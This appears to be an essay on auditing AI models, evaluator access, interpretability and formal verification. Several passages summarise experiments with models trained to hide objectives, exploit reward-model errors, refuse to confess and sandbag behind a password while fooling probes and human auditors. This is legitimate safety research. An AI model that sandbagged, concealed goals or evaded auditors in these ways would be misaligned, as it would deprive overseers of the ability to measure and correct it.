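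Black-box tests also often require little technical skill, and an auditor doesn't have to redesign them when the developer changes the architecture. By contrast, fine-tuning a large model properly can take weeks or months of preparation unless the developer shares its code and settings.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can compare forms of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the process that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

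This result is weaker support for deeper access than it looks, because it compares only one team with three. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

Taylor and colleagues, who included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, made the game harder. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not underperform but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to tell the two kinds apart.

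In an easier practice round, transcripts and prompting had mostly been enough. In the real game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, and found the sandbagger it had missed. This raised its score to two out of five, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

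The red team had defeated the black-box methods by training its sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also set them off. Training was the most effective method. Training on one correct worked example was enough to make the sandbaggers perform at full strength, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An examiner could therefore use training to measure what a model can do, but not to tell whether it had been sandbagging. With one blue team and so few models, the experiment is weak evidence of how often each method would work. The red team also built the underperformance in directly, and sandbagging that arose in some other way might be easier or harder to find.

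Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess in one of two ways. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

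| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue varied raw texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus having the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus choosing the first words of its replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

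The first five rows use black-box methods. In the three best, a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts. Without those prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary conversation. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

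Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. Sometimes it followed false leads, because "honest" versions of a model, for example, often reported faults they did not have. In other cases it failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The low scores of the white-box tools therefore partly reflect the skill of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might get more out of them. All the main results also come from variants of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with flaws that the researchers had deliberately trained in.

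Even so, these results don't clearly show that an examiner needs weights most. They do show that "black-box" covers many different levels of access. A public chat window usually won't let anyone write the start of the model's reply or make the model write the user's messages, so a company can restrict an examiner considerably without the question of weights coming up.

Looking inside did sometimes help the investigator decide what to ask. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With conversation alone, the investigator identified this in one run out of 16. With a tool that broke the activations into recognisable concepts, the investigator noticed concepts related to regulation, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight runs. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports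 something similar for bias. Its white-box method often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed that the risk was real, so the bias could be detected from outside with the right inputs.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is easier to read than activations and often more revealing than the answer. It doesn't fit neatly into the five forms of access because the model produces it as ordinary text, but the company can choose to hide it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that assessment, the companies let METR see the chain of thought of internal models.

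A suspicious passage in a chain of thought gives an examiner good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the text may omit things that affected the answer. Casper and colleagues note that language models' justifications tend not to be faithful to their actual reasoning, and Claude's schoolbook account of its addition was a small example. There may also be no relevant reasoning to read. The red team trained Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it, and an examiner would have found no plan in the text. She can partly test a chain of thought by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning accounts for the change in the answer, but this again depends on choosing the right inputs.

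### Access in 2026

Some outside testing still resembles Ashby's sealed box. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days, through the kind of interface programmers use to send queries to a model. METR wanted to know whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model has the aims its developer intended. METR drafted the summary in the model's system card, the safety document released with it, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

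For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies had already also shared non-public evidence with METR. They could decide which of this evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the report. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon backed the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They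 may not inspect customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of the text, and the evaluators may object to this in public.
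- METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Much of METR's access is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. An evaluator who can talk to staff and read internal test results may learn more about a company's decisions than one who has only the weights. But a company would find it hard to give full white-box access while keeping its architecture secret, so "employee-like" access doesn't necessarily mean access to everything.

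The commitments are also voluntary, and the companies choose their examiners. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

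Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an earlier arrangement at Anthropic, separate from the embedded evaluators. From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked there with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR needed this deeper access because it could not have measured the rate of improvement by querying a released model.

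METR also used its access to check Anthropic's own account of the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed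 up. His second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the risk METR was assessing. It also means that an evaluator may be unable to publish the evidence most relevant to the danger, however much the company lets the evaluator see.

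## Whether transparent models are safer

Better access would not satisfy Kalmykov and Kalmykov. They want a transparent system to supervise the opaque one, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can trust a decision only if they can trace what caused it.
2. They can trace every decision of a symbolic system, because each symbol stands for a concept and each step follows a rule.
3. They cannot trace the decisions of a neural network, so they learn about its mistakes only afterwards, from what it does.
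4. Human supervisors are too slow and expensive to check the network themselves, and relying on them largely defeats the purpose of automation.
5. A symbolic system should therefore check the network, both during training and when it makes decisions.

Premises 2 and 3 are true of only some systems. A clerk can trace three loan rules, but nobody can understand thousands of intersecting ones. Researchers have also traced part of the computation that leads Claude from "Dallas" to "Austin". Premise 4 is clearly right about speed.

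The conclusion is hard to reconcile with premise 1. Suppose a symbolic checker approves a network's decision to lend. The checker can show that the decision breaks no rule, but its causes are still spread over the network's weights. If people could trust a decision only by tracing its causes, they could not trust this one, even with the checker's approval. The argument works better with a weaker premise, that people can trust a decision if a system they understand has checked that it meets the right conditions. Trust then depends on the choice of conditions and the reliability of the check. Kalmykov and Kalmykov offer little evidence on either, since their working examples are ecological simulations and none supervises a neural network.

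### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia study, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers in that study wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

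The researchers rejected the network anyway. A less accurate but readable method in the study had learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who needed that treatment.

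The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they didn't know of. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose a logistic regression model, whose asthma weight they could correct by hand.

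Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with some pairwise interactions on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.858, slightly better than an ensemble of trees (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and this was visible in its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the original researchers had not noticed.

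This is good evidence that readable models help people find dangerous patterns. It is weaker evidence for a symbolic checker, because the asthma rule was itself a readable if-then rule. A checker that applied it correctly would have approved the wrong decisions. People caught the mistake because they knew something about hospitals that the rule left out. They also needed outside knowledge to repair the model. Deleting the asthma term makes the model ignore asthma, although asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay at home. The data can't show how high that risk is, because hospitals had usually treated these patients intensively.

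Whether the rule is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care.

### Do people notice a clear model's mistakes?

Specialist researchers found the asthma rule while studying a model before anyone used it on patients. Most people use a model one case at a time, when they have a decision to make. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing inside the model helps in that situation. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

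In the first experiment, most participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which used either two or all eight of the features they could see. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predicted price. Another group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's estimates came from how the experimenters presented the model.

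The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of floor space. It therefore overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. The experimenters put two of these at the end of the test, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom apartment with three.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | How well people with the clear model corrected the three-bathroom price |
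|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse than people with the black box |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse again |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants saw a warning about odd apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where copying the model's price would have been more accurate, on average, than adjusting it. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003 in the first experiment). On the real two-bathroom apartment, their estimates were further from the actual sale price than those of people with the black box,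 and people with no model were more accurate than both groups.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a message pointing out the combination removed the disadvantage. The third also fits, though it changed more than one thing. Participants studied each apartment before they saw the model, and they had their own first estimate in front of them when they gave their final answer.

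The participants were members of the public who received a small payment to use one simple model, and doctors or loan officers might do better. Transparency did help the experimenters, who designed the trick apartments by reading the weights. The results suggest that a transparent model is more useful to someone looking for its faults than to someone using it. They also suggest that an automatic warning can help more than another look at the weights, which modestly supports automatic checks.

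### A rocket whose code was open

The engineers who prepared the first Ariane 5 rocket were experts, and its code was open to them. It broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. A program that aligned the navigation unit before launch kept running after lift-off. It did so to meet a requirement from Ariane 4 that did not apply to Ariane 5.
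2. The program converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
3. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The back-up unit ran the same software and had already shut down, a fraction of a second earlier.
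4. The main computer treated an error message from the navigation unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that its boosters came loose, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The engineers had analysed the code and found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four of them. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief against flight paths. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification.

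Kalmykov and Kalmykov complain that people learn about a neural network's decisions only after the fact. The same was true here of ordinary code, even though an engineer could follow every step of it. Traceability did help afterwards. The Board began work on 13 June and published its explanation on 19 July, with recommendations for the next flight. An accident caused by a large neural network might have taken much longer to explain.

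The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the software. The supplier had built a unit that shut down after an error because the specification required it. A clearer programming language would not have corrected a wrong assumption about the flight path.

### From reading a model to proving things about it

People miss errors even in code they can read, so it makes sense to have a machine do some of the checking. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification. Suppose the lender wants to prove that its three rules never approve anyone whose repayments exceed 30% of income. Rule 1 classifies every such loan as unaffordable, rule 2 refuses every unaffordable loan, and rule 3 applies only to applicants whom rule 2 has not refused. Together, these steps prove the claim for every possible applicant.

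The same approach works for the small loan network. Take the specification that, other things being equal, an extra missed payment never raises the score. Each hidden unit is either positive or zero, and within each combination the score is an ordinary weighted sum. A verifier can therefore take the combinations one at a time. Both units are zero only if all three inputs are zero, which leaves three cases:

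| Hidden units | Change in score for each missed payment |
|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ both positive | −1.48 |
| Only $h_1$ positive | −1.92 |
| Only $h_2$ positive | +0.44 |

The last case, which includes applicants with very long service, violates the specification. The verifier finds these applicants by elimination, so nobody has to guess whom to test. It needs exact equations, but the proof doesn't depend on $h_2$ having a clear meaning. People can therefore prove properties of a system they cannot understand.

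Size is a bigger obstacle. A network with 100 hidden units of this kind has up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or more than $10^{30}$. Verifiers can rule out many of these combinations in groups, but proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put forward the strongest version of this approach. Their system has three parts:

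- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

The loan proofs needed no world model because they concerned only inputs and outputs. A specification such as "no one comes to harm" needs one, since harm depends on what happens after the AI acts. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so the world model can allow for a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each of them.

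This proposal doesn't require anyone to trace the AI's decisions, so the AI can remain uninterpretable. People don't need to follow the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check even a proof that is extremely hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI systems will do most of the work of finding proofs. Some of their suggested applications are quite narrow, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

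The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof that the system is safe for $n$ steps justifies confidence of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

that it will be safe in reality. With an error rate of one in a million, this is 99.9% over 1,000 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is only 37%.

Critics soon focused on this weakness. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that engineers had understood the practical limits of verification for decades, and that people should be extremely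 sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. In a comment on the article, a supporter of the approach accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion, and expected much more powerful adversaries and AI systems much better at mathematics within a decade. A reply by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats Dickson's article and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantial critiques.

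Dalrymple and colleagues had already given a partial answer by arguing that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The Ariane 5 failure supports their argument. The Inquiry Board noted that the navigation unit's specification did not state the limits within which the unit would work, and that stating them would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. But a proof based on the Ariane 4 trajectory would have given false confidence, so someone still has to compare the stated assumptions with the facts.

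### "Stop if a pedestrian is ahead"

Consider a self-driving car with a simple rule: if the symbol PEDESTRIAN is true, brake. The car travels at 13.4 metres per second, about 30 miles an hour. It takes half a second to start braking, then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 19.5 \text{ metres}$$

A verifier can therefore prove that the car will stop in time whenever the symbol becomes true while a stationary pedestrian is at least 20 metres ahead, provided the brakes and road behave as assumed.

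In this car, a neural network sets the symbol PEDESTRIAN from camera images. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand. Over a million encounters, the rule will fail to stop the car about a thousand times. The proof remains correct in those cases, because the network had set PEDESTRIAN to false.

Proving that the detector is right would require a formal definition of which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole car instead, for example that it must not hit anyone. They also allow a specification to use neural networks to connect words such as "pedestrian" to the physical world, a practical compromise that puts a black box inside the checker. The Kalmykovs' symbolic supervisor would face the same difficulty whenever it received images, sound or ordinary speech. It would have less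 trouble with a computer program, which is already made of symbols, or with a loan form, provided the entries were true.

Engineers can add a second detector. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. Independence is hard to guarantee, as Ariane's two navigation units showed. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors that check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a back-up system if they don't. A fog monitor would help, but it would need to detect fog reliably.

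Even with a perfect detector, the rule itself would be incomplete. It doesn't mention cyclists, a child at the kerb who is about to run into the road, or the lorry close behind that will hit the car if it brakes hard. The lender's proof is also limited, since it would hold even if the lender refused every applicant from one part of town. Engineers can add conditions, but only for harms they have thought of and can describe precisely enough for a verifier. This is hardest for open-ended systems. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on the user's health, what the user does next and many other facts that no one has put into the world model.

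Kalmykov and Kalmykov want the symbolic system to supervise training as well, which could make an incomplete specification more dangerous. Training that rewards a network for passing the check rewards any behaviour that passes, including harmful behaviour the rules don't cover. Under Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite here, a measure that works well in normal situations can stop working once a system is optimised to score well on it. A network is less likely to learn to exploit gaps in the rules if the checker is used only after training, to block bad decisions.

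### Trust without tracing

Computational reliabilism conflicts more directly with Premise 1. Doboszewski and Elder describe it as the view that people are justified in believing a program's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They compare programs to scientific instruments such as microscopes, which people can learn to trust without knowing how they work. On this view, the lender could trust an opaque model with a long record of good predictions, provided the new applicants were like the old ones.

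Ariane 5 is some evidence for this view. The engineers read the code and left the fault in place. The Inquiry Board found that feeding the navigation unit simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. Someone running that test would not have needed to see the code.

Reading the pneumonia model, however, exposed a mistake that ordinary testing would have missed. Caruana notes that the model gained accuracy on the test data by predicting that asthma lowers risk. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so more tests of this kind would only have strengthened confidence in the rule. To expose the mistake, a test would have to withhold intensive care from asthmatics, which no hospital could ethically do.

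Testing also often misses rare failures, especially those that people deliberately try to cause. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even for accidental failures, a failure rate estimated from random tests is reliable only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

That condition can fail without any change to the system. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses one person in 10,000 by day and one in 55 at night, and 5% of its tests took place at night. Its overall miss rate in testing is about one in a thousand. If half of its real encounters are at night, the rate rises to about nine in a thousand. The system can also change its own surroundings. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, so the cars'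 earlier safety record no longer applies.

Systems that behave differently under test are even harder to evaluate, because more tests may produce more misleading results, as with the sandbagging models that fooled the blue team. Someone could also plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find without already knowing it. A proof that covers every input avoids these problems, because it holds whether or not the system can tell a test from real use. A checker that examines each real decision has a similar advantage.

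This is a better argument for the Kalmykovs' supervisor than the one they give, and it does not depend on tracing the network's reasoning. It applies best to decisions with a clear, checkable limit, such as a maximum drug dose. A checker can compare every proposed dose with the limit, as long as the patient's weight and other details in the record are correct.

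## Known mechanisms and the first barrier, opaque mathematics

A checker can easily confirm that a dose does not exceed the maximum, but it needs a model of the world to predict a decision's effects. The Kalmykovs accept only one kind of model as fully transparent. They developed this standard in an ecology paper on the spread of lawn grass, nine years before they applied it to AI.

### The scale from black to white

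Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2015), in *A white-box model of S-shaped and double S-shaped single-species population growth*, sort models of complex systems by how much of the mechanism they show. Their black-box models describe how a whole system behaves without representing its parts. One example is Verhulst's equation for a population in a limited space:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

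Here $N$ is the number of plants, $r$ is their growth rate when there is plenty of room, and $K$ is the largest number the habitat can support. No term stands for an individual plant or its neighbours. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which the Kalmykovs put in the same class, extend this approach to interacting species.

Grey-box models combine the white-box and black-box approaches. The Kalmykovs' example is a grid model by Silvertown and colleagues, in which five grass species invade one another's territory. The grid shows which plants are neighbours, but invasions occur at random, at rates taken from experiments.

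A white-box model shows every event at every level of the system, like a mechanical watch in a transparent case. The Kalmykovs build theirs as deterministic logical cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change together according to one local rule. In a deterministic automaton, nothing is left to chance. The Kalmykovs call such an automaton "necessary but not sufficient" for a white box. Its rules must also come from a theory of the subject, because an automaton with arbitrary rules may have little to do with what it models, such as real grass.

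The Kalmykovs' test is stricter than the mechanism criterion. Newton's account of the solar system meets the mechanism criterion because it derives the planets' orbits from the sun, the planets and the gravity between them. It fails the Kalmykovs' test because its equations treat space and time as continuous.

The Kalmykovs' ban on chance also means, oddly, that a modeller can make a grey model whiter on their scale by replacing a measured probability with an invented deterministic rule. Silvertown's invasion rates came from experiments, whereas the Kalmykovs' plants all live for exactly one step and have at most three or six offspring.

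Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024) are less strict about games. In *A white box solution to the black box problem of AI*, a version of their preprint on symbolic AI, they call chess a white-box model and a cellular automaton by nature. They accept that chess players move one piece at a time, and attribute this to the limits of human imagination. But the rules of chess don't determine the next position, since they let White choose from 20 first moves.

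The referee of the 2015 paper raised a more practical problem in PeerJ's *Review History*, warning that white-box models risk becoming "computer games without relevance for the real problem" when nobody knows the details of the mechanism. The referee needed little convincing of the value of white boxes, but recommended against publication and could not make sense of the claim that the model "hyper-logically provides automatic deductive inference". The editor accepted a revised version without a second report from the referee. That version includes the warning about arbitrary rules and keeps the claim about hyper-logic.

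### One plant on a hexagonal grid

The model itself is simple enough to run by hand. It imitates grasses that spread through underground stems. Each cell has six neighbours, has room for one shoot, and is free, living or regenerating, which means recovering after the plant there has died. At every step:

- A living plant dies, and its cell starts to regenerate.
- A free or regenerating cell with at least one living neighbour gains a living plant.
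- A free or regenerating cell with no living neighbour is free at the next step.

Suppose the grid is empty except for one plant. Six cells surround it, then a ring of 12, then 18, so ring $k$ has $6k$ cells. After one step, the first plant is dead and its six neighbours are alive. After two steps, those six are dead and the ring of 12 is alive. The centre is alive again too, because it was next to living plants while it regenerated. From then on, every ring the grass has reached alternates between alive and regenerating at each step.

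| Step | Where the living plants are | Living plants | If all six offspring of every plant survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Centre | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Ring 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Centre, ring 2 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 36 |
| 3 | Rings 1, 3 | 6 + 18 = 24 | 216 |
| 4 | Centre, rings 2, 4 | 1 + 12 + 24 = 37 | 1,296 |
| 5 | Rings 1, 3, 5 | 6 + 18 + 30 = 54 | 7,776 |

These counts match those that Kalmykov and Kalmykov report for a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where the grass has not yet run out of room after five steps. On an unbounded grid the pattern continues forever, and adding up the rings gives a formula for it. At odd steps,

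$$N(t) = 6(1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + t) = \tfrac{3}{2}(t+1)^2$$

and at even steps the count is half a plant below $\tfrac{3}{2}(t+1)^2$. The population therefore grows with the square of time.

The last column of the table shows growth without competition. The six plants at step 1 could produce 36 new ones, with six offspring each, but only 13 cells are available. The model explains the slower growth by showing which plants compete with each other.

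The explanation stops at the level of the plant. The rules describe what plants do, as Verhulst's equation describes what populations do, but they don't explain why a shoot dies after one step or how roots, light and nitrogen are involved. Every mechanistic model stops at some level, and it can be white-box only down to that level.

The Kalmykovs also used the model to explain a more complicated population curve, which looks like one S on top of another. When each plant can have only three offspring, on alternate sides, the grass leaves gaps as it spreads. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges join, the advancing fronts go all the way round and run into areas that already have some grass. Growth then almost stops for five steps, picks up again from step 53 as the fronts fill the gaps, and ends at step 98.

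Verhulst's equation cannot produce this double curve, and anyone watching the automaton can see how it arises. But when the Kalmykovs gave the same grid ordinary edges instead of joined ones, they got a single S-shaped curve that levels off slowly. They acknowledge that joined edges do not exist in real ecosystems, so the double curve may never occur on a real lawn.

### Verhulst's equation from the bottom up

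While a population is small, the term in brackets in Verhulst's equation is close to one, which leaves

$$\frac{dN}{dt} \approx rN, \qquad N(t) \approx N(0)\,e^{rt}$$

This is exponential growth, in which four times as many plants produce four times as many new ones. In the grass model, a patch expands only at its edge, and a patch with four times as many plants has an edge only twice as long. Its growth follows roughly

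$$\frac{dN}{dt} \approx \sqrt{6N}$$

An ecologist who counted 13 plants at step 2 and 24 at step 3, and assumed exponential growth, would expect about 11,000 plants at step 13, but the automaton has 294.

Both kinds of growth give an S-shaped curve because they level off when space runs out. An ecologist who has only counts might therefore fit $r$ and $K$ to a lawn and draw the wrong conclusion about how the grass spreads. The Kalmykovs rightly warn about this mistake.

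They go further, though, and say that equations like Verhulst's cannot give mechanistic insight even in principle. Suppose a field has $K$ sites, each with room for one plant. Every plant scatters seeds at a rate $r$, each seed lands on a random site anywhere in the field, and it takes root only if the site is empty. A fraction $1 - N/K$ of the sites are empty, so with many plants the population grows at a rate of

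$$rN \times \left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

This is Verhulst's equation, derived from individual plants and their interactions. The model differs from the grass model mainly in where the offspring go. The equation is therefore a black box when it is used to model a lawn that spreads through its stems, but a summary of the mechanism when it is used to model a plant whose seeds blow everywhere.

A formula can also be easier to understand than the simulation behind it. A person can use the formula to calculate in a minute that 1,503,001 plants are alive at step 1,000, whereas running the automaton to that step requires updating up to three million cells over and over.

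### Engineers draw the line elsewhere

Many engineers would call a suitable set of equations white-box. *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics* (Rebner, Mittelstät and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems engineering and control theory commonly divide models. A black-box model relies only on input-output relationships learned from data. A white-box model derives its predictions from explicit equations for known processes. Grey-box models combine data with partial knowledge of the system. For example, a grey-box model might consist mainly of known equations, with a learned component for one reaction rate that nobody has derived.

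This usage is close to the mechanism criterion. It allows continuous quantities, so Newton's model of the solar system counts as white-box. It also reserves "grey" for models with gaps in their theory, whereas the Kalmykovs also call a model grey if its rules are explicit but include chance.

Rebner and colleagues illustrate why mechanism matters with a regression model that estimates the share of living cells in a culture from the light that passes through it. The predictions look convincing. But as a culture ages, the number of cells, the fluid around them, and the way cells and fragments scatter light all change. The model may be responding to any of these changes, and its predictions could fail with a different growth medium or instrument. In Rebner and colleagues' teaching sequence, students use a controlled experiment and a second analysis to separate the possible causes, which moves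 the model from a black box towards a grey one.

White-box models in this sense often represent complex biological systems badly, because researchers understand only some of the relevant processes. Rebner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also worried the referee.

### Where the four barriers come from

The 2024 preprint carries the idea of the transparent automaton over to AI. Kalmykov and Kalmykov say that failing to overcome any one of their four barriers would keep symbolic AI from wide use. In full, the barriers are:

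1. Most mathematical methods are opaque, because they cannot keep track of the local interactions between the parts of a system.
2. The terms of natural language are implicit, loose and ambiguous, which causes errors in automatic reasoning.
3. There is no general ontology of the world. Without one, scientists lack a common understanding of concepts, and nobody can formulate ethical principles that humans and AI would share.
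4. The number of possibilities often explodes when a program searches for the best solution, and checking them all could take longer than the universe will last.

The Kalmykovs say in one passage that researchers identified these barriers between the 1970s and the 1990s, and in another that symbolic methods ran into their problems half a century ago. The second date fits combinatorial explosion, for which they cite James Lighthill's 1973 report on the state of AI. But for opaque mathematics they cite only their own publications, from 2015 to 2021.

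The complaint is older, but it comes from ecology. The 2015 paper cites a 1987 article by David Tilman to support the claim that ecologists study populations without their mechanisms, and a 1988 article by Huston and colleagues to support the claim that most ecological models leave out individuals. Neither point concerns AI, and the Kalmykovs seem to have added this criticism of population models to a list of older problems in symbolic AI.

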